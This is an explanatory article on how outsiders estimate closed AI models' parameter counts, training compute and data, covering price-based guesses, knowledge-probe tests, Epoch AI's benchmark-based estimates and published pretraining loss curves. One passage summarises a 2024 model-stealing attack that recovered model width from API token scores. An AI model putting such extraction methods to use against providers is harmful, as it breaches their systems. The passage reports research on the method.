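Nesov assumes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the 10-trillion-parameter model. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5 and $5 for Opus 4.6. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 has at most about twice as many active parameters as Opus 4.6, mainly because Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4. Nesov treats Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 as the same size, despite the threefold difference in their prices, and estimates that the Opus 4 series has about 650 billion active parameters.

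Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion in December 2026, after Anthropic published a limit on the compute behind most of that year's Claude models (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*). Nesov also lowered the assumed utilization from 60 or 70 percent to perhaps 40 percent, to keep the profit margin realistic.

The two versions would cost almost the same to run. On H100s at $2 an hour, using 8-bit arithmetic, processing a million input tokens would cost about 61 cents for a model with 650 billion active parameters at 60 percent utilization, and about 63 cents for one with 450 billion at 40 percent. Even if Anthropic published its exact cost per token, outsiders couldn't tell the two sizes apart without knowing its chip utilization.

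## Testing what a model knows to estimate its size

Inferring a model's size from its answers alone would avoid the unknowns that make price-based estimates so imprecise, because the answers don't depend on what the developer charges or how fully it uses its chips. The best-known attempt, from April 2026, produced an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two researchers who checked the work got 1.5 trillion from nearly the same data.

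Researchers had already extracted some exact figures from closed models in 2024. Developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets other software send text and receive replies. At the time, some APIs also revealed some of the probabilities behind each reply. A language model's last step turns its internal representation of the text into a score for every token it could write next. Those scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the representation, so an outsider who collects scores from enough prompts can work out how many numbers there are, which is the model's width. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method to confirm, for less than $20, that two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. A model's size also depends on its number of layers and experts. Major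 providers have since removed or restricted the features this method needed, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper found that response times and the little that APIs still reveal can support a rough estimate of size. In its tests on open-weight models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimate was off by about 53 percent on average.

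### Obscure facts take up space

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's size from its written replies alone. Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, asks models for facts that they can't work out by reasoning. A model that has learned arithmetic can multiply two numbers it has never seen together, but it can reliably give the date a particular museum opened only if training stored that date in its parameters.

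Earlier experiments that Li cites found that language models can store only roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits, or two to five parameters. Better training methods can help a small model reason like a larger one, but they can't make an arbitrary date fit in fewer parameters.

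The limit alone is of little use for estimating a real model's size, because the answers to 1,400 questions, at 9 bits each, would fit into a few thousand parameters. Li's questions are therefore a sample of what a model knows, much as a vocabulary test uses a few dozen words to estimate how many thousands a person knows. Li estimates a model's size by comparing its score with the scores of open-weight models whose sizes are public. The calculation does not use the figure of 2 to 4 bits.

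The sample has to range from famous facts to very obscure ones. Web pages mention a few facts constantly and a huge number only once or twice, and larger models retain more of the rare ones. Li expected each tenfold increase in size to add roughly the same number of points to a model's score, a pattern earlier studies of rare facts had found.

### Seven tiers of questions

The test has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers. Li assigned questions to tiers by trying them on six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the tier of the first model that answers it correctly, and questions that none of the six can answer go into tier 7.

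| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Example of a fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
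| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is located |

Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one didn't, taking this as a sign that the question was ambiguous. This removed about 15 percent of the candidate questions. Some questions are still in odd tiers. The date of the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, so the model with 7.6 billion parameters presumably got it wrong.

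OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82 percent of its candidate questions fell into the two easiest tiers, even when Li asked for harder ones, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer science researchers. Most of the other 97 were handwritten.

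The questions about researchers ask for a person's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Without the second part, a model could often be right by guessing a popular field.

All the questions in the top three tiers come from Wikidata or the researcher records, and 43 percent of them are about computer scientists. The largest models already answer nearly all the questions in the lower tiers, so their estimated sizes depend mostly on how many questions they can answer about little-known computer scientists, towns and museums.

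### From a score to a size

In the first version of the paper, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Naming a researcher's field without supporting detail earned half a point. Li averaged the points within each tier and then averaged the seven tiers. Li called the result accuracy, though it isn't the percentage of correct answers.

Li plotted the accuracy of 89 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size and fitted a straight line. Each tenfold increase in size added about 14.7 percentage points. Turning the line around gives the size of a model from its accuracy:

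log₁₀(size in billions) = (accuracy − 0.132) ÷ 0.147

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent:

(0.719 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 ≈ 3.993

10^3.993 ≈ 9,800 billion parameters

The paper's figure is 9.7 trillion, and the small difference comes from rounding. The formula gives the logarithm of a model's size, so small changes in accuracy change the estimated size a lot. A model could gain one percentage point by answering 14 questions correctly instead of refusing them, which would raise its estimated size by 17 percent. A gain of ten points would multiply the estimate by almost five.

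To test the line, Li left out each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line to the other 88 and estimated the missing model's size. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 68.5 percent of the models and within a factor of 3 for 87.6 percent. Li gave a 90 percent prediction interval of a factor of 3 either way, or 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, which is as narrow as the range for Epoch AI's most confident label. But the test used only models of 1.6 trillion parameters or fewer, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 was six times that.

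### A hidden floor and ambiguous questions

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran Li's code and found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero, though the paper said it didn't. A small model that got 20 of a tier's 200 questions right, refused 60 and answered 120 wrongly should score −50 percent for that tier, but the code would record 0. If this happened in two of the seven tiers, the model's overall accuracy would be 14 points too high, about as much as a tenfold increase in size would add.

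Small models guess more on hard questions, so this floor raised their scores the most and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a lead of a few points implies a much larger difference in size. Using a revised set of questions, Li later found that a tenfold increase in size added 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 without it.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who shared a name with another established researcher. Others asked about places or works with the same name as other Wikidata entries. The reviewers couldn't filter out every problem automatically. For example, one question asked when Oxford University was founded, which could mean when teaching began there, around 1096, or when it received its royal charter, in 1248.

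Removing the floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5's standard mode from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion. Removing the flagged questions as well lowered it to 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

The correction made the method match its description without making it more accurate. Without the floor, open-weight models lie further from the line, and the prediction interval widens from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7. Sturgeon and Chan warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the model's likely size. They saw the change as evidence that the method's results depend too heavily on how the researcher sets it up.

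### Li's reply

Li accepted the criticism. AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, as a test of what they could do, and nobody else had reviewed the work before its release. Li then recalculated the estimates with different penalties for wrong answers, with and without the floor, and also fitted the line only to mixture-of-experts models, since the leading closed models probably use that design. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 in trillions of parameters.

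| Scoring | Line fitted to all open-weight models | Line fitted to mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Half a point, with floor | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Half a point, no floor | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| One point, with floor | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| One point, no floor | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 5.5, though all come from the same replies. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results ranged from 6.4 to 41 trillion parameters, and using only the Wikidata questions gave 163 trillion. Li concluded that the paper should have reported a range and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

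Li originally chose the scoring rule that best fit the open-weight models, but the best rule depends on which models are included. With all 89, the best of these rules is a half-point penalty with the floor, which gives an estimate of 8.3 trillion. With only the mixture-of-experts models, it is the same penalty without the floor, which gives half that.

### The revised method

Li published a revised version in July 2026. It drops the penalty, so a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. No tier can then have a negative score, and the question of a floor disappears. Li also removed questions with ambiguous names or answers, which left 1,311, and fitted the line to 93 open-weight models. The new formula is:

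log₁₀(size in billions) = (accuracy − 0.242) ÷ 0.159

GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6 percent, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. The interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li again left out one model at a time, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, slightly smaller than the first version's 1.59. The estimate was within a factor of 2 of the actual size for 72 percent of the models.

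| Model | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 3.5 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 538 billion |

The changes more than doubled the size estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut the one for Claude Opus 4.7 by a factor of about 7. The first version's interval for Opus 4.7 was 1.4 to 12 trillion parameters, and a factor of 3.2 around the new estimate gives 170 billion to 1.7 trillion. These ranges barely overlap, though each is supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true size.

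Li's reply had already estimated GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters without a penalty. The revised paper treats the penalty the same way and gets 4.7 trillion, so most of the difference probably comes from cleaning up the questions. Removing less than a tenth of them seems to have lowered the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

Li argues for dropping the penalty because doing so leaves researchers fewer settings to adjust until the answer looks right. That is a good reason to prefer the rule, but it doesn't show that its estimates are more accurate. Penalties of up to two points, with a floor, fit the open-weight models about equally well. Across all the penalties Li tried on the revised questions, with and without the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.0 to 4.9 trillion parameters.

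### What held up

The link between size and knowledge held in every version of the analysis. In the revised version, size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy among open-weight models. The test could support a reasonable guess at the size of a new open-weight model from a familiar developer.

The link also seems stable over time. On reasoning tests, small models keep catching up with older, larger ones. According to one estimate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given level halves every three and a half months. If stored facts had followed that trend, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.2 points a month among models of the same size. In the first version, Li found a change of −0.1 points a month across 96 models released between September 2023 and April 2026, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Sturgeon and Chan repeated this analysis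 with several adjustments, including one for differences between developers, and also found no meaningful trend.

This gives the method an advantage over ordinary benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predicts size poorly because scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Among the same 30 open-weight models, size accounted for 52 percent of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores and 90 percent of the variation in scores on Li's questions. Scores on OpenAI's SimpleQA, which also tests factual recall, tracked size almost as closely as scores on Li's test, though only ten models had published SimpleQA scores.

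For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy follows total parameters more closely than active ones. In the revised version, total parameters account for 67 percent of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41 percent. This makes sense because any expert can store facts, even if it is idle for most tokens. The method therefore estimates total parameters, which can be inferred only indirectly from prices and speeds.

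Those percentages overstate the advantage of total parameters. Most of the mixture-of-experts models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so active size varies too little to explain much. Sturgeon and Chan pointed out that when Li predicted the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

### Beyond the largest open-weight model

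DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the largest model used to fit the line. The only other models in the fit with about 1 trillion parameters or more are versions of Kimi K2. The revised line predicts an accuracy of 75 percent for a model the size of V4-Pro, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both score above 80 percent. Their size estimates therefore assume that the line stays straight above V4-Pro's size, where there are no models of known size to check it.

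The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, which the formula would convert to 58 trillion parameters. If it starts to flatten below that size, the formula underestimates the largest models. Li accepts that estimates above 1 trillion parameters are uncertain by more than a factor of 3.2. Even within the range of known sizes, V4-Pro is an awkward reference point, because the test puts its non-thinking mode at about a tenth of its actual size.

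Tier 6 shows how little the open-weight results reveal about the size of the leading closed models. In the first version, V4-Pro scored 1 percent in this tier, and accuracy hardly rose with size among the open-weight models. GPT-5.5 scored 43 percent in its thinking mode. That score alone made its estimated size about 2.6 times larger, although the open-weight results gave no basis for judging how many parameters such a score requires.

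Gemini 3.1 Pro's tier 6 score is high by design. It is one of the reference models, and a question could enter that tier only if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly. Li left Gemini 3.1 Pro and several related models out of the main ranking.

### Refusals and training data

A model that declines to answer questions it could answer can look smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6 percent on the revised test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1 percent. From these scores, the revised formula estimates about 1.1 trillion parameters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 billion for Sonnet 4. Refusals are a more plausible explanation for this gap than Anthropic replacing a model with one 22 times smaller. Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

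Changing the penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve this problem. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 looks about four times larger than Claude Opus 4.7, at 2.2 trillion parameters against 538 billion. With a one-point penalty and the floor, both come out at 1.2 trillion, and with a two-point penalty Opus 4.7 comes out slightly larger. The estimates shift with the penalty because GPT-4.1 tends to guess and Opus 4.7 tends to refuse.

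Training data can also change a model's score without changing its size. Li found that models' ability to recognise a researcher depended heavily on how much had been written about the researcher's work. On average, models recognised 44 percent of researchers in programming languages but only 18 percent of those in computer architecture, whose work had slightly more citations. Tutorials, course notes and blog posts may explain much of the difference. A developer that trained on more of this material, or repeated it more often, could get a higher score from the same number of parameters. If developers replaced obscure web pages with synthetic text about mathematics and code, their models would look smaller than they are.

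The questions may also become less useful once they are public, because future models could train on the answers. Li says in one part of the paper that the questions should remain private and in another that the release includes them. Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026) is a public repository for evaluating models and reproducing the results, and this openness let Sturgeon and Chan find the floor. Li says that creating new questions from the same sources would take only a few hours of computing.

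### A method that gives only a minimum

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests memory by giving a model short passages from 37 widely copied texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asking for the next word. This gives models less reason to refuse. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in training data should matter less than they do in tests of obscure facts.

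Nikolić measured how accuracy rises with size in 19 dense open-weight models, then used the results to set a minimum size for other models. The minimum was correct for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models in the study, but it ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size, so multiplying it by a fixed number would not give a reliable estimate.

For closed models, the method gives at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 111 billion for GPT-5.4, which rules out very little. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is more useful, because its minimum of 405 billion is eight times the 49 billion that Li's formula gives. The two methods also give opposite trends for Anthropic's small models. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, Li's estimate fell from 158 to 65 billion in the first version, while Nikolić's minimum rose from 35 to 49 billion.

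## Inferring training compute from benchmark scores

When a developer has published too little about a model's chips, cost or architecture, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and developers usually publish scores even when they publish little else. These benchmarks are, however, a poor guide to a model's size.

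### From a score to a compute figure

Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for the models whose training compute it wants to estimate and for reference models whose compute it already knows. The benchmarks include GPQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits a curve that shows how the reference models' scores rise with training compute.

The curve is S-shaped because scores have limits. The weakest models do about as well as guessing, scores climb as compute grows, then they level off near the maximum. Researchers use similar curves for reinforcement learning, where *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found them more stable than power laws, the usual choice for pretraining.

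Take an invented test with four choices per question, on which guessing earns 25 percent. If C is the training compute, the fitted curve might be:

score = 25 + 75 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀ C − 24)))

On this curve, a score of 80 percent corresponds to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 82 percent to 5.9 × 10²⁴, or 1.24 times as much. A two-point gap matters much more near the top, where 95 percent corresponds to 5.7 × 10²⁵ and 97 percent to 1.3 × 10²⁶, or 2.3 times as much. An easy benchmark is therefore of little use for estimating a strong model's training compute, since a few badly written questions could double the estimate.

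Each benchmark gives its own estimate, and Epoch takes the median. If five benchmarks gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the median would be 3 × 10²⁵, while the average would be 12 × 10²⁵ because of a single odd result.

A curve fitted to older reference models would overestimate a newer model's compute, because older models needed more compute to reach a given score. For its estimates of leading models from 2024, Epoch used only reference models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. It expected closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more efficient than Llama 3. Epoch can also combine the benchmark estimate with any evidence it has about a developer's hardware.

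### How far off the estimates were

Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute from the reference group and estimating their compute as if it were undisclosed. In one test, it removed the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model removed | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
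| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. This range is too wide for Epoch's Confident label but well within the limit for Likely.

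The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute, probably because DeepSeek trained it unusually efficiently. The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B were much closer, but that may be partly luck. Removing its smaller relatives as well should have made its compute harder to estimate, yet the error shrank from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2.

The test covers only six open-weight models from three developers, so it can't show how well the method works for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose training methods may differ more from those of the reference models. Five of the seven estimates were too high, which is the error to expect when a developer is more efficient than the reference group.

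### The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch used these estimates in a list, from around mid-2025, of 33 models that had probably crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Epoch found candidates by reviewing releases from companies with enough chips, checking the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and searching leaderboards for models that matched the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, three earlier models it believed had reached the threshold.

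Seven models on the list seem to have compute figures based on benchmark scores alone: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If the estimates were too high by the average factor of 2.2, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the threshold and GPT-4 Turbo would be right on it.

For two more models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch combined benchmark scores with details of the hardware or the developer's other models. Benchmarks may also have influenced some other estimates indirectly. Epoch estimated the training compute of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 by assuming that Anthropic had scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an error in the older model's figure would carry over to both.

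The list includes eight models without a compute figure. Three of them generate video, which has no standard benchmarks. Epoch compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. People preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch judged that these models had probably used more compute. This is reasonable evidence that they are above the threshold, but it doesn't show by how much.

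GPT-4.1 is on the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. That reasoning is risky, since GPT-5 came out even later and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch also identified 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. For some, the range around the estimate included 10²⁵. For others, Epoch had too little information for an estimate but suspected the model might be above the threshold because of its leaderboard rank and its developer's resources. The video models Kling and Seedance are in this group. If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would be 55 instead of 33.

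### Better training looks like more compute

Epoch's method attributes a model's entire score to compute, so it overestimates the compute of any model whose training includes improvements that the reference models lack.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro with less than half the pretraining compute, which shows how far off such estimates can be. If DeepSeek had published V4.1-Flash's scores but not its compute, the estimate from a fitted curve that passed exactly through V4-Pro would have been about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the true figure of 4.3 × 10²⁴.

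Epoch could reduce this error by using newer reference models, but it needs to know their training compute. According to a reply in a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data is much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. New reference models therefore have to be mostly open-weight, and they may not show what the leading closed developers can do with the same compute.

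Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores because Google had released it later than the other models in the exercise, so the estimate would probably have been too high. But Epoch apparently did use benchmark scores for GPT-4.5, which also came out in February 2025.

The benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too low, since it is about half the lowest figure calculated from the model's chips and training time. OpenAI may have used its compute less efficiently than the reference developers did, or the curves may have been unreliable for a model larger than any in the reference group. Either way, dividing every benchmark estimate by a fixed number to allow for better methods would have made this one less accurate.

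### Reasoning models

Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on compute used after training. If a user lets a model think for longer, it can score higher, and the fitted curve would then give two different estimates of the same model's training compute.

Reinforcement learning also counts as training compute, but a FLOP spent on it doesn't raise scores by the same amount as a FLOP of pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a separate curve for this stage, with its own upper limit and its own rate of approaching it. A high score could come from a large pretraining run followed by a little reinforcement learning, or from a smaller run followed by a lot, so one score isn't enough to determine how much compute went into each.

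The method is least useful for leading models, which trackers particularly need to estimate, because most of them now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. This probably helps explain why so many recent models have no compute figure.

### Why the estimates can't be reused

Epoch AI warns against including compute figures that it inferred from benchmark scores when studying how closely compute and scores are related. Users of its database can filter out these figures by estimation method.

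These figures lie close to Epoch's curve because Epoch used the curve to produce them. Adding them to the plot would make compute seem a better predictor of scores than it is. It would also hide progress in training methods. If V4.1-Flash were plotted at its inferred 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would appear to have matched V4-Pro by using the same amount of compute rather than by using compute more efficiently.

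### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The index describes what a model can do without estimating what went into it.

The index borrows its statistics from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A third number, the benchmark's steepness, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In simplified form:

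expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a steepness of 0.1, the expected score rises to 73 percent for a model 10 points above the difficulty and 88 percent for one 20 points above it. The software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together until the expected scores fit the actual scores as closely as possible.

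The index can compare two models even if they weren't tested on the same set of benchmarks. If one has scores on benchmarks A and B and the other on B and C, their results on B help to place all three benchmarks on the same scale. The index can therefore cover several years, even though each benchmark becomes too easy after a while.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an arbitrary scale, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15 percent more capable than one that scores 130. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent extension of the index, matches Epoch's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium thinking setting, at 150. It also divides ability into four skills, because a single number can hide large differences between models with the same average.

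The scores are uncertain too. In the data for *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. In 2026 Epoch changed its statistical method to give better-justified ranges, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

The index has an advantage over estimated compute for studying progress because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, estimates capability without using release dates or compute. Researchers can therefore compare the index with disclosed compute figures without the circularity that affects Epoch's benchmark-based compute estimates.

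The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The cause is still unclear, though reasoning models arrived at roughly that time. Anyone who converted the scores into compute with an older curve would have inferred a sudden rise in training compute, even if much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

### What pretraining loss measures

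In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that separate pretraining from later improvements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

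Both published pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. For each token, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average over all the tokens, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and at 25 percent the loss would be 1.39. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

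OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. Anthropic's figures range from 0.313 for the first Claude, in 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

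Only the shapes of the two loss curves can be compared, because each company used its own data and its own units, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The first Claude's much lower loss therefore doesn't show that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and even on the same text the loss depends on how each model divides it into tokens. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50 percent, for an average loss of 0.69 per token. Another model treats the word as one token and gives it 25 percent, for a loss of 1.39. Both gave the whole word the same probability, but the second model's loss per token is twice as high.

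Differences in how models divide text into tokens could also be a problem within one company's curve. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

### Lower loss but a lower score

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

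| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower text-prediction loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

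An estimate based on capability would therefore give o3 more training compute than GPT-4.5. But the losses suggest that o3 began with a weaker pretrained model and gained its lead in later training. They don't measure how much compute that training took, so we can't tell from them which model used more in total.

The scores aren't perfectly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with publicly available ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 in the same way, because both are OpenAI models. Kaplan concludes more broadly that loss sets a minimum for a model's capability, and that later training can raise capability well above that minimum.

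### What a tracker can learn from loss

A tracker could use the curves to work out which releases share a pretrained model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, as one would expect if OpenAI had built all three on the same base model or on close relatives. If so, a tracker could use one pretraining estimate for all three and separately estimate only the compute for later training. Equal losses don't prove a shared base, since different models can predict text equally well.

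The curves also help date improvements in pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Thompson's table lists GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at the same size, so it doesn't show this change.

Loss can't replace an estimate of size or compute, because better data and training methods can lower it without more parameters or compute. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have similar losses, but GPT-4o is about an eighth the size if Erdil's estimate is right.

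The recent faster fall in pretraining loss is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one. The capability index sped up much less, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

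Raschka would like the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, to show how much of the fall came with larger training runs and how much from better methods. Anthropic has published only an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which isn't enough to draw it.

The curves include unreleased models that would otherwise be missing from the trackers. OpenAI's curve has one, with a loss of 0.732. Anthropic's has three, the best of which reached a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. A tracker could record these models with their loss and capability and leave the compute field blank.

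Such figures may become less trustworthy if regulators or companies use them to set limits, as Pachocki has proposed. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, and still get the same performance after reinforcement learning. Customers would notice if a model did worse on real tasks, but they never see its pretraining loss.

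## Estimating how much data a model was trained on

Better data can lower a model's loss and raise its scores, but neither figure shows how much data the developer used. Outsiders need that amount to apply the rule of six. When a developer withholds it, they usually estimate it by adding up the sizes of the datasets the developer probably had, or by multiplying the model's size by a typical number of tokens per parameter. Published figures also measure different things, so two correct figures for the same model can differ widely.

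### Five sizes for GPT-3's data

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 to give its training data at least five sizes:

| What the figure counts | GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the prepared datasets | 499 billion |
| Words in the prepared datasets | about 374 billion |
| Tokens processed in training, including repeats | 300 billion |
| Different tokens processed in training | about 238 billion |
| Raw size of the prepared datasets | about 753 gigabytes |

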